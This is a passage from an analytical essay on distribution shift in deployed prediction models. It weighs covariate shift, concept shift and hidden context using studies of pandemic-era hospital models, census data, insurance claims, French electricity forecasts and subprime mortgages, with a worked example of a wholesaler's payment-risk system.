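It is unclear whether this well-known case was a concept shift. In their *New England Journal of Medicine* letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the spurious alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which is a change in P(X). They also write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is a change in P(Y|X). One of the letter's authors chairs the Michigan committee that withdrew the model, so the account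 is first-hand, but it includes no measurements. Wong and colleagues think cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the rise in the share of patients with alerts. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show whether an alert had become a worse sign of sepsis.

Researchers also disagree on how to classify the pandemic. Duckworth and colleagues used it as an example of data drift, a change in inputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives it as an example of concept drift, because models that forecast the number of patients in a hospital encountered a sicker mix of admissions. But a sicker mix is a change in the patients, which need not change what any given patient's data mean. Anyone citing the pandemic as evidence for one kind of shift should check what the researchers measured.

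In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. They found no significant change in AUROC between years and no surge of alerts during the pandemic. At the heart centre, the sepsis model raised alerts for 12.8% of cases in 2019, 12.5% in 2020 and 12.8% in 2021. At the community hospital, the rate rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, but the rise began before the pandemic. These are yearly averages, which could hide a surge of a few weeks, and the surge at Michigan may have been that short.

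### Changes that doctors notice and the PSI does not

Supporters of the view that crises disturb the inputs can also point to surgery in Munich. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) built models to predict deaths after surgery. In the first wave, April and May 2020, the patients were older and sicker, and the share of emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8%.

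A surgeon would call that a different workload, but the population stability index (PSI) of the emergency share is only 0.014. For the standard five-grade scale of how ill a patient is before surgery, with the two rarest grades combined, it is about 0.03. Both values count as no substantial change under the rule that banks use, so that rule would not have flagged some of the evidence doctors find most convincing. With 2,251 patients in the first wave, a significance test on the emergency share would easily have detected the change. Whether a crisis shows up in the inputs therefore depends on the detector as well as on the crisis.

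The model's AUROC on these patients was 0.914, compared with 0.951 before the pandemic. Only 22 of the patients died, so the estimate is rough and the two confidence intervals overlap. The AUROC recovered to 0.944 by the second wave without retraining.

When Andonov and colleagues added first-wave patients to their neural network's training data, the retrained network scored 0.747 on patients treated in the following months, while the old version scored 0.907. They conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early on a change that may not last. That seems sensible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the retrained network did worse even on held-out patients from its own training period, so some of the decline may have come from an unlucky training run. Their other type of model, built from decision trees,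 declined much less, from 0.931 to 0.907.

### What an alarm is worth

All this evidence comes from a period when everybody knew something had happened. To judge an alarm, an operator also needs to know how often it goes off when nothing is wrong.

In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022), Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues at IBM used data from March 2022 to monitor three working models that forecast sales of individual products at individual shops. Each day they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the inputs and forecasts with the training data, and a week later they checked the forecasts against actual sales. Every test showed a highly significant difference, but the forecasts remained as accurate as before, and the researchers judged that none of the changes mattered in practice.

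The test went off because there was so much data, as in du Pisanie and colleagues' example of the male clients. The smallest of the three sets had about 332,000 combinations of product and shop, enough for the test to go off when the two cumulative distributions differ by a third of a percentage point at their widest gap. For the largest set, with 13.5 million combinations, a twentieth of a point is enough. On 20 March the gap for one model's forecasts was 6.5 points, about twenty times the threshold, but the curves for the two samples still had nearly the same shape.

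Eck and colleagues hoped to find a measure that would warn of worse forecasts in advance. They could not test any measure properly because the forecasts never got worse, and they point out that their data covered a short period. A longer study might have found a useful measure. But the alarm was on for the whole of this ordinary month, which is the baseline against which someone would have to judge a crisis.

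The studies can be sorted by whether a detector had something to register and whether the model's performance suffered:

| | Performance held up | Performance got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or scores clearly changed | Kore and colleagues: chest X-rays in Ontario<br>Duckworth and colleagues: Southampton, early March 2020<br>Williams and colleagues: ranking of patients near Perth<br>Eck and colleagues: sales forecasts, no crisis | Duckworth and colleagues: Southampton after lockdown<br>Williams and colleagues: bed counts near Perth<br>Andonov and colleagues: Munich surgery, first wave (uncertain)<br>Wong and colleagues: sepsis alerts (more alerts, accuracy not measured) |
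| Little or no change | Cabanillas Silva and colleagues: German heart centre | No hospital study; only Solozobov's loans with switched outcomes |

The top row supports the view that a crisis disturbs the inputs, since in most of the pandemic studies the inputs changed detectably. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes a similar pattern in a much larger system, an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalization or death. Its performance declined between 2016 and 2021, most sharply during the pandemic, when the mix of patients and their use of hospitals and laboratories also changed suddenly.

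But the top row also has cases in both columns, so an operator who learns only that the inputs have changed cannot tell which column the model is in. Southampton was in both within a single month. The Perth model was in both at the same time, in one column for ranking patients and in the other for counting beds.

The Perth figures show how little evidence an alarm provides when it is nearly always on. The PSI of the presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, so it was in alarm for at least seven of the eight quarters before 2020. Even if it were certain to be in alarm during a crisis, the ratio described earlier could be no more than 8/7, or about 1.14. Someone who put the chance of a crisis at 1% could raise it only to about 1.1%.

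A hospital can fix this by comparing current patients with recent ones instead of those from 2016 and 2017. Kore and colleagues did so, and their detector raised an alarm when the first wave arrived and again when it ended. But once a crisis has lasted three months, two 30-day samples separated by a 30-day gap both fall within it, so the detector no longer has pre-crisis patients for comparison. An operator who missed the first alarm may not get another until conditions improve.

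The time since a patient's last visit was a better signal near Perth, because its PSI was below 0.25 in 2018 and 2019 and above 0.25 in most quarters after 2020. Nobody could have known beforehand to watch this variable, and monitoring every variable produces more false alarms.

### The empty cell

No hospital study in the table includes a model that got worse while its inputs stayed the same. This is only weak evidence that crises disturb the inputs, because the researchers chose the pandemic for its visible effect on who came to hospital, and most of them set out to study changed inputs. A crisis that left the inputs alone would not have attracted a paper about data drift. The only way to find such a crisis is to measure outcomes during a period when no monitor went off, and few people have a reason to do that.

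A routine change in hospital testing may be an example of concept shift that leaves inputs looking normal. Doctors measure troponin, a protein in the blood, to diagnose heart attacks. Finlayson and colleagues list the move to more sensitive troponin tests as a change that alters what a detectable level means, since the new tests pick up amounts that the old ones missed. When two hospitals made this upgrade in 2015, the monitoring pipeline described in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no data shift. It did detect a change in the number of two other blood tests that doctors ordered at another hospital. This doesn't prove that the troponin upgrade harmed any prediction, but it suggests that a change in what a result means can be harder to detect than a change in how often doctors order a test.

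The hospital models also had unusually detailed inputs. An emergency department records a patient's age, complaint, means of arrival and history, so a pandemic could show up in many of them. Near Perth, the complaints changed a great deal but the vital signs hardly changed. A model that received only the vital signs of the same patients over the same six years would have had almost nothing to set off its monitor. An AI agent that pays invoices from a supplier's name, an amount and a due date may be more like the model with only vital signs.

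## The case that hidden change is missing context

How normal the inputs looked near Perth depended partly on which ones a monitor tracked. The third view extends this to all hidden shifts, holding that a shift is hidden only from a system that doesn't receive the variable that changed. The wholesaler's orders looked the same before and during the crisis because the system received only their size. If it had also received data on which buyers' banks had stopped letting customers withdraw money, its inputs would have looked very unusual.

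### Mild weather in Siberia

The idea dates back to at least 1996, when Widmer and Kubat published *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. They pointed out that when a program learns a concept from one labelled example at a time, the right answer may depend on a condition the program never receives. For example, "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa, and the rules for forecasting weather change with the season.

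Their most practical example was a program that decided which computers in a cluster were overloaded and should pass work to others. Its only inputs were the lengths of each machine's processor and disk queues. Whether a given queue meant overload depended on the kind of jobs running, including how much memory they needed and how often they used the disk. When the mix of jobs changed, the right decision for the same queue lengths could change too.

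Widmer and Kubat wrote programs that infer a change of context from their own mistakes, and did not propose adding the missing variable. The programs learn from a window of recent examples. They discard a fifth of it if accuracy is below 70% and falling, or if their description of the concept suddenly becomes more complicated. One version also stores old descriptions so that it can reuse last winter's rules when winter returns.

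In a test with three sorting rules that repeated in a fixed cycle, this version usually recovered faster than one without a memory once the rules began to repeat. But it couldn't determine how many contexts there were, and it usually stored four to seven descriptions instead of three. Before the cycle repeated, it did worse on the third rule than the version without a memory, because it sometimes retrieved an old description that didn't apply. Mislabelled examples also caused problems, since a run of errors looks much like a change of context.

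These programs are given the right answer immediately after each prediction, but the wholesaler gives its buyers eight weeks to pay, so it will have received 8,000 orders before the first outcome from the crisis arrives. The wholesaler would do better to record the context itself, if it can.

### One event, two kinds of shift

Let c stand for the context, here whether the buyer's bank is open or frozen. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that an order of type x goes unpaid and that its buyer's bank is in state c is P(Y|x, c) × P(c|x). The bank must be in one state or the other, so adding up over the states gives the overall chance that the order goes unpaid:

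P(Y|x) = Σ P(Y|x, c) × P(c|x), summed over c

The unpaid rate for a type of order is therefore an average of the rates in each context, weighted by how common each context is. If the weights change, the average changes, even if the rate in each context stays the same.

Suppose that 10% of the wholesaler's orders come from buyers with frozen banks in normal times and 50% in the crisis, and that this share is the same for routine and large orders. The unpaid rates for each combination of order and bank never change:

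| | Bank open | Bank frozen | Average when 10% are frozen | Average when 50% are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders | 0% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Large orders | 5% | 55% | 10% | 30% |

For large orders, the average unpaid share is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% before the crisis and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30% during it. These rates match the original example, so with the same 80:20 mix of orders the overall unpaid share again rises from 3.6% to 14%.

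Only P(c) has changed. A system that receives only the order size undergoes a pure concept shift, because its inputs are the same and their outcomes are different. A system that also receives the bank's status undergoes a covariate shift, because frozen banks have become more common and each combination of order and bank still leads to the same outcomes. The population stability index for bank status is

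PSI = 0.4 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) − 0.4 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88

which is more than three times the usual alarm threshold. A significance test would need very few orders to detect the change. If it raises an alarm when at least five of the last 20 orders come from buyers with frozen banks, it has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a 99.4% chance of detecting the crisis. The wholesaler receives 20 orders in about an hour.

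The system would also make better decisions without an alarm or retraining, even if nobody knew there was a crisis. It would have learned that orders from buyers with frozen banks go unpaid more often than the wholesaler's break-even rate of 15%, and would refuse them. In the crisis it would earn $11,000 per 1,000 orders received, whereas the system that uses only order size loses $11,000.

In general, as long as the rates P(Y|x, c) stay fixed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the change in context is at least as large as that of the concept shift it causes. In the example, the divergence per order is 0.51 for bank status and 0.10 for outcomes given order size. A monitor that tracked bank status would collect about five times as much evidence per order as one that tracked unpaid invoices, and would do so eight weeks sooner.

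### When the context affects the inputs too

The example assumes that a frozen bank doesn't change what a buyer orders. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the hidden variable is a confounder, meaning it affects both the inputs and the outcome. When the confounder's distribution changes, P(X) and P(Y|X) can both change, even though the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same for each value of the confounder.

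A single hidden cause can therefore produce covariate shift and concept shift together, which may have happened in the hospitals during the pandemic. This possibility also makes the second and third views easier to reconcile, since a crisis would change the inputs to the extent that its hidden context affected them.

But the effect on the inputs can be small. Suppose that buyers with frozen banks place large orders 29% of the time and other buyers 19%, perhaps because the first group is stocking up on credit. If the share of buyers with frozen banks rises from 10% to 50%, the share of large orders rises only from 20% to 24%. The PSI of order size is then 0.009, far too small to trigger an alarm, while the PSI of bank status is still 0.88.

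Reddy and colleagues also studied proxies, variables that carry some information about the hidden one. In a simulation, the outcome rose with the input in every setting, but differences in the hidden variable between settings led a regression on the pooled data to learn the opposite. Adding summary statistics of the input in each setting, such as its average and spread, corrected the direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions further, and adding the hidden variable itself gave the best predictions. The summary statistics worked because the hidden variable had affected the inputs. They would not help the wholesaler in the original example, where the orders stay the same.

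A proxy could be useful there even if it were fairly unreliable. Suppose the wholesaler buys a news service that flags 80% of buyers with frozen banks and mistakenly flags 5% of the others. Assume again that order size is unrelated to bank status. The share of flagged orders would rise from 12.5% to 42.5% in the crisis, a PSI of 0.49. Using the rates it learned in normal times, the system would refuse large orders from flagged buyers and ship everything else, which would earn $4,750 per 1,000 orders. The concept shift would be much smaller than before, but some would remain because the unpaid rate for large orders without a flag would rise from 6% to 14%.

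### English in Puerto Rico

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the earlier version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on census survey data from 20,000 Californians. The model used nine attributes, including education and occupation, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they applied it to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points. Using their method for separating the causes, they attributed 89% of the loss to concept shift.

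To find out why, the researchers fitted one model to Californians and another to Puerto Ricans, then compared their predictions for different kinds of people. The predictions differed most for college graduates in business and education jobs. Such jobs usually depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected that English ability was the missing variable. Their data set did not include it, but the survey had asked about it.

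When Liu and colleagues added English ability to the inputs, the loss they attributed to concept shift fell substantially, and all 22 learning algorithms they tried became more accurate in Puerto Rico. They believe that, with English ability included, the same attributes lead to roughly the same income in California and Puerto Rico. It probably helped that California also has many residents who speak little English, because a model can learn what a variable implies only if the variable varies in its training data.

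This result supports the third view in this case, because much of what looked like a change in meaning was a difference in one variable that the Census Bureau had already recorded. But the researchers chose the case to illustrate a method, and they call it a heuristic vignette, not a rigorous analysis. The shift was also from one place to another in ordinary times, not during a crisis. The researchers measured the model's accuracy, not whether a detector would have raised an alarm.

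Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) give a second census example in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The model did not use education, which affects employment and differed between the two samples. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Cai and colleagues constructed this shift to show that their method could find it, so the example illustrates the formula above on real records but does not show how often such cases arise.

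*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides broader evidence. Across 16 tabular data sets, it compared models that used all the available variables with models that used only those that plausibly cause the outcome. The models with all the variables were more accurate in the original setting and also in the new one, where one might expect the causal variables to hold up better. Reddy and colleagues think the extra variables help because they act as proxies for hidden ones. This is a reason to give a system more inputs, even some that have no direct effect on the outcome, though Nastl and Hardt allow that other data sets might give a different result.

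### Somebody has to choose the variable

Liu and colleagues found the missing variable only after looking at the incomes of people in Puerto Rico, which is like a wholesaler already having the unpaid invoices. A wholesaler setting up its system before a crisis would have to guess which conditions might matter, and the next crisis might involve a closed port or a cyberattack on a payment processor instead of frozen banks. The guess might also be right for one crisis and useless for another. When Liu and colleagues moved the same Californian model to South Dakota, adding English ability made no significant difference.

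Programs can do some of this work. In *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning*, Widmer (1997) described two that learn to detect changes of context while learning their main task, and reported substantial gains in accuracy on some problems. These programs still need a variable that reveals the context, and labelled examples to identify it. An AI agent that reads the news would not need anyone to choose that variable in advance, but it might not connect a report about a bank with an order for shelving.

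The context may also be impossible to record. A bank in difficulty has strong reasons to hide its difficulties, and a buyer whose account has been blocked may not tell the seller, so the first sign outside the bank might be an unpaid invoice.

Adding today's date to the inputs makes the third view true by definition. Any concept shift that begins on a particular day then becomes a change in the inputs, because no earlier order carried that date. But every day has a new date, so the monitor would raise an alarm every day, and the model would have no past data to learn from for any new date. The third view is therefore informative about a particular crisis only if there was a context that somebody could have recorded in time and that a model could have learned from.

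### A context the model has never met

Suppose the wholesaler records bank status, but no buyer's bank froze during the years covered by the training data. The column contains "open" in every row, so the model can't learn anything from it. It learns that routine orders are always paid and that 5% of large orders are not. When the banks freeze, the model receives the new value but will probably ignore it. If so, it ships everything and loses $11,000 per 1,000 orders, like the system that never had the column.

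The monitor would detect the shift. The reference share of frozen banks is zero, so strictly speaking the PSI becomes infinite with the first frozen order. But the model would still have no useful response. Similarly, if Southampton's emergency department had added a coronavirus test result to the inputs of its admission model in early 2020, the model would have had no earlier patients with a positive test to learn from.

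A few examples may not be enough either. If one order in a thousand came from a buyer with a frozen bank, 20,000 past orders would include about 20 such cases, of which perhaps four would be large. Four orders are too few to estimate an unpaid rate of 55% with any confidence.

Research on hidden confounders has the same limitation. Reddy and colleagues mention earlier work that assumes overlap, meaning that the confounder's values in the new setting also occurred in training. For inputs that were rare or absent in training, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting labelled examples and retraining. That is good advice for moving a model from West Virginia to Maryland, but in a crisis, collecting labelled examples means waiting for the losses to happen.

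Until they arrive, the wholesaler could stop automatic approval whenever an input has a value that wasn't in the model's training data. A person would then decide, using knowledge about banks that isn't in the order records.

The same context can lead to different outcomes in a crisis. In normal times, a buyer whose account is frozen may borrow elsewhere or regain access within days. When half the banks have frozen accounts, the freeze may last for months and the buyer may have nowhere else to borrow. Even buyers whose banks are open may have customers who can't pay them. If the unpaid rate for large orders from these buyers rose from 5% to 20%, the system would keep shipping the orders at a loss, because the buyers would still look safe based on its inputs. This would be concept shift even with the extra variable, because P(Y|x, c) would have changed.

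A supporter of the third view could correctly reply that the system was missing another variable, such as the share of all banks that had frozen, but this variable would be close to zero in every ordinary year. The contexts that matter most in a societal crisis apply to everyone at once, so even a long record of orders may contain only one or two examples of them. For ability in English, by contrast, every Californian in the training data was a separate example.

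### More variables, more alarms

Adding variables also produces more false alarms, because each variable adds a test. For a change as big as the one in bank status, the Bonferroni correction solves this with only a short delay in detection. Suppose the wholesaler tracks 100 variables, so each test must have a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The alarm for frozen banks would then need eight of the last 20 orders instead of five. The chance of detecting the crisis within 20 orders would fall from 99.4% to 87%, but another hour of trade would make up the difference.

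The correction doesn't help with changes that are real but harmless, such as ordinary movements in exchange rates, fuel prices or the number of news stories about banks. Suppose the wholesaler tracks 30 context variables, each of which makes a noticeable but harmless move in one ordinary week in 20. If the moves are independent, at least one variable sets off an alarm in 79% of ordinary weeks. Even if a crisis always set off an alarm, an alarm would be only about 1.3 times as likely in a crisis as in an ordinary week. If the wholesaler tracked only bank status, an alarm could be 20 times as likely in a crisis as in an ordinary week.

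The wholesaler could reduce this noise by monitoring the system's decisions instead of every variable behind them. A harmless move in fuel prices shouldn't change which orders the system approves, but the rise in frozen banks would cut its approval rate from 90% to 50%. This works only for contexts the system has learned to respond to. If the training data contained no frozen banks, the approval rate would stay at 100% throughout the crisis, and the only useful alarm would come from the monitor on frozen banks, mixed in with harmless alarms from the other variables.

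## How much of the damage came through changed meaning

Whether the wholesaler should put up with noisy monitors on banks, fuel and exchange rates depends on how a crisis would cause its losses. An ordinary input monitor can point towards trouble from unfamiliar orders but misses familiar orders that now go unpaid, so the noisy monitors are more useful if those unpaid orders cause most of the loss. Statisticians can measure how much of a particular model's loss comes from each source once the outcomes are known, but the best measurements so far compare different places or different ordinary years. The evidence from real crises is less exact and comes mostly from single cases.

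### Splitting a loss of accuracy in two

Suppose a crisis raises large orders from 20% to 40% of the wholesaler's total, and raises the unpaid rate from 2% to 10% for routine orders and from 10% to 30% for large ones. The system approves everything, so every unpaid order is a mistake, and its error rate goes from 3.6% to 18%. Part of that 14.4-point rise comes from large orders, the riskier type, making up more of the total, which is covariate shift. The rest comes from each type of order becoming riskier, which is concept shift.

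Cai and colleagues, who studied the move from West Virginia to Maryland, designed a method for telling these apart. They compare old and new outcomes on a single mix of inputs, the shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of input x before and after the change, its weight is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

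For the wholesaler, this gives a mix of 72% routine orders and 28% large ones. The error rate then moves from its old value to its new one in three steps:

| Mix of orders | Outcomes | Error rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (20% large) | Old | 3.6% | |
| Shared (28% large) | Old | 4.24% | 0.64 |
| Shared (28% large) | New | 15.6% | 11.36 |
| New (40% large) | New | 18% | 2.4 |

Changing the outcomes while keeping the orders the same accounts for 11.36 points, or 79% of the total (the Y|X share). The changed mix accounts for the other 21%. Under a bank's usual rule, that change in mix would count as small because its PSI is just under 0.2.

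The split matters because the remedies differ. If the damage came from a change in the mix of orders, the wholesaler can reweight its old records to resemble the new orders and retrain on them without waiting for new invoices. Reweighting won't fix the model if similar orders now turn out differently, because the old records still show the earlier outcomes.

With two types of order, you can do this sum by hand. With dozens of attributes, hardly any two cases are alike, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are equally large, each old case is weighted by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier confidently places in the correct sample therefore get almost no weight. The weighted average errors give the two middle rows of the table.

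The method needs outcomes from both periods, because the third row records which orders went unpaid during the crisis. It needs fewer outcomes than retraining would. In the census example, Cai and colleagues assume there are enough labelled records from Maryland to test a model but not enough to train one. The wholesaler would still have to wait eight weeks for its first figures, so it could use the method to explain a loss but not to prevent one.

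The method also needs inputs that occur in both periods. If a kind of order appears only during the crisis, there is no old unpaid rate to compare with the new one, and the method attributes the whole loss on such orders to the changed inputs. This can distort the answer. Suppose the wholesaler moves its customers to an emergency order form with an extra field when the crisis begins. The classifier can then separate every new order from every old one by the form alone, so no shared distribution is left, even though the customers and goods are the same as before.

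Even with good overlap, the share depends on which mix of orders is used for the comparison. The higher unpaid rates add 10.4 points, or 72% of the total, on the wholesaler's old mix, and 12.8 points, or 89%, on the new one. The shared distribution is a sensible compromise and gives 79%, while another compromise that Cai and colleagues considered gives 76%. They found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on this choice, so it seems safe to read 79% as "most of the total", but not as different from 76%.

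The result is also a net figure, so if a crisis makes the model worse for some customers and better for others, the two effects cancel. And it applies only to one model with one set of inputs, not to the crisis in general. When Liu and colleagues added a measure of English ability to their income model, its loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to about two.

### Many places and few years

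Liu and colleagues applied the method to five sets of tabular data, three from US census surveys and two from traffic records. They picked out seven shifts to represent a wide range:

| Shift | What the model predicts | Accuracy lost, in points | Y\|X share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Whether a taxi ride exceeds 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
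| Mississippi to Hawaii | Whether someone moved house | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Severity of a road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger to older Californians (artificial) | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

Their broader count is harder to interpret. They write that 169 pairs of settings lost more than 8 points of accuracy, and that concept shift caused more than half the loss in 87.2% of these pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. But 169 is also the number of all the natural pairs in the testbed, and at least one of those, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost less than 8 points. Both percentages give a whole number of pairs only if the total was 47, 94 or 141, so they probably describe only the pairs that lost more than 8 points. The paper's introduction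 gives 80% for what seems to be the same count. Whichever figure is right, concept shift caused more than half the loss in most of the pairs with large losses.

In a November 2024 revision covering five tabular datasets and 60,000 method configurations, Liu and colleagues again found that Y|X-shifts were the most common kind.

These numbers give only limited support to the first view because they are mostly about geography. Of the 169 pairs in the 2023 version, 166 compare two places and only three compare two years. Liu and colleagues write that changed inputs were prominent only in the shifts over time. A model moved from Mississippi to Hawaii meets different rents, employers, family ties and many other things that no census form records, while a wholesaler has the same customers, products and town in March as in February.

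That doesn't make 13% the right figure for a crisis either. It comes from one state and one question, over seven years in which much of the change was slow. A bank run can change the meaning of an order more in a week than the link between New Yorkers' attributes and their insurance changed in seven years. The data ran to 2021, the second year of the pandemic, but the paper's highlighted comparison ends in 2017.

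They attribute the large shares to information missing from tabular data. A row in a table holds nine or eighteen facts about a person, but her income also depends on many others. They suggest that pictures and sentences usually contain most of what is needed to label them, which would make concept shift rarer there. This is plausible for a photograph of a truck, but less so for an email asking for early payment, where the model must predict the sender's solvency and the text doesn't mention it.

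### A thousand predictions from insurance claims

The broadest evidence on shifts over time comes from American health insurance. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used the records of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its models used a patient's last 30 days of claims to predict whether one of 242 outcomes, such as a diagnosis of bronchitis, an abnormal blood test or a colonoscopy, would occur in the next three months. The study treated each outcome in each year from 2015 to 2020 as a separate task, for a total of 1,010 tasks.

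For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year's patients. They counted the task as shifted if the older model's AUROC was lower by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

Only 98 of the 1,010 tasks shifted, and 62 of those were in 2020. Since there were at most 242 tasks in any one year, at least a quarter of the 2020 tasks shifted, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the earlier years. Most of these models therefore suffered little harm in ordinary years, and the harm was a good deal greater in the pandemic year. Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these came from clerical changes. For example, laboratories changed the formula they used to report kidney function and began filing some patients' results under a different heading, even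 though the patients' kidneys were no different.

The inputs also changed in 2020. Ji and colleagues found 781 features whose frequency differed between the last nine months of 2019 and the same months of 2020. Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell, as did eye examinations, mammograms and chemotherapy, while telemedicine grew.

From this they suggest that domain shift, rather than concept shift, may be the common cause of the 2020 failures. In a domain shift, a patient's underlying health leads to the same outcomes as before, but the records reflect that health differently. For instance, diabetes claims fell in 2020 while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. People still had diabetes but were not going to appointments for it.

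That is only partly a change in the inputs. In 2019, a month without a diabetes visit was some evidence that a patient's diabetes was mild or absent. In 2020, it might only have meant that the patient was staying home. So P(Y|X) may well have changed along with P(X), and for the same reason. Ji and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two changes, so nobody knows how much of the damage in those 62 tasks came from each.

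Their clearest examples of concept shift come from outside the pandemic. In 2019, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received a specialist consultation in hospital dropped from 7.5% to 1.8%, because Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, had stopped paying for such consultations. In 2016, the share of patients receiving nursing care within three months of leaving a nursing facility rose from 16% to 55%. In the first case, at least, the patients' records could have looked the same before and after the payment change.

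The scan also shows that methods that start from a fall in accuracy, such as decomposing the drop, can miss a shift. The model trained on 2019 data to predict colonoscopies scored better in 2020 than in 2019, so there was no drop to decompose. But a model trained on 2020 data scored much better still. Colonoscopies had become rarer, and the old model was missing a pattern that it could have learned from 2020 data. Comparing each model only with its own past performance would have missed 61 of the 98 tasks that Ji and colleagues identified.

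### Tuesdays that looked like Saturdays

France's lockdown in March 2020 is a better test of normal-looking inputs, because electricity forecasts use some inputs that a pandemic hardly changes, such as temperature, or doesn't change at all, such as the calendar.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports the errors of a standard model used by researchers at Électricité de France, France's main electricity supplier. The model adds up the effects of the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature and a few related variables, with a separate version for each half-hour of the day. The researchers trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39% of demand from September 2019 to 15 March 2020. The error rose to 4.83% in the first month of the lockdown, then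 fell to 3.12% from mid-April to early June.

The model forecast too much demand because offices and factories had closed, and the daily consumption curve on working days had come to resemble a Saturday's. The dates and temperatures were similar to those in its training data, but the demand that went with them was new. The model had no input for the French government's lockdown order.

The model did have two inputs that responded, demand at the same time on the previous day and in the previous week. Within a day or two of the lockdown these were unusually low, and a monitor tracking them could have detected the drop. They revealed the shift because they were earlier values of the outcome itself, which this system could use as inputs since meters report demand almost at once. The wholesaler has no such input.

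Receiving the lower demand figures did not correct the forecasts either. When the researchers adjusted the model to the lockdown data, the only coefficients that changed noticeably were those on past demand, so that input had changed in meaning as well as in value. The weight on Sunday's demand in forecasting Monday's fell, because a quiet Sunday was now followed by another quiet day instead of a busy start to the working week. The weight used for Saturdays rose.

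People found the error straight away and corrected the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues then tried to automate the correction with a Kalman filter, a procedure that revises a model's weights after every new observation. A cautious version, which assumes that the weights are nearly constant, had an error of 4.81% in the first month, about the same as the unadjusted model. The error was 2.79% when the researchers specified a break on the day they took as the start of the lockdown, which let the filter revise its weights quickly from then on. Both versions received the same demand figures and differed only in this date, which a person had supplied.

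Another version was adjusted using the change in demand in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. For the first two days of the French lockdown, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the standard model. It did badly later because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand. Combining all the models, including one that treated every day as a Saturday, cut the first month's error to 2.54%, still almost twice the error in normal times.

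Obst and colleagues did not calculate the share of the damage that came from a change in Y|X. For a model that used only weather and dates, the share would presumably be close to 100%, because more than seven years of training data included plenty of spring weather and weekdays. The share would be lower for their actual model, because its inputs also included demand figures, which were unusually low, but nobody has worked out how much lower.

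### Mortgages that looked a little safer

In the American mortgage market, the change took years. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. Rating agencies and investors used statistical models to predict how many of these loans would default. The models relied on what economists call hard information, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

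A lender can also collect soft information, which it can't easily prove to anyone else. A loan officer who interviews an applicant may learn that he is about to lose his job, or suspect that somebody has inflated the valuation of the house. Finding this out costs money, which is worth paying if the lender will keep the loan and bear any loss, but not if it will sell the loan to investors, who set their price by the credit score and can't check the rest. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues argue that as the share grew, lenders stopped collecting soft information.

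The same credit score came to describe a different group of borrowers. In 1997, a mortgage borrower with a score of 600 had often also satisfied a loan officer who asked difficult questions. By 2006, a borrower with that score might have been approved on the score alone. In a later version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe this as a change in "the mapping from observables to loan defaults", which is concept shift.

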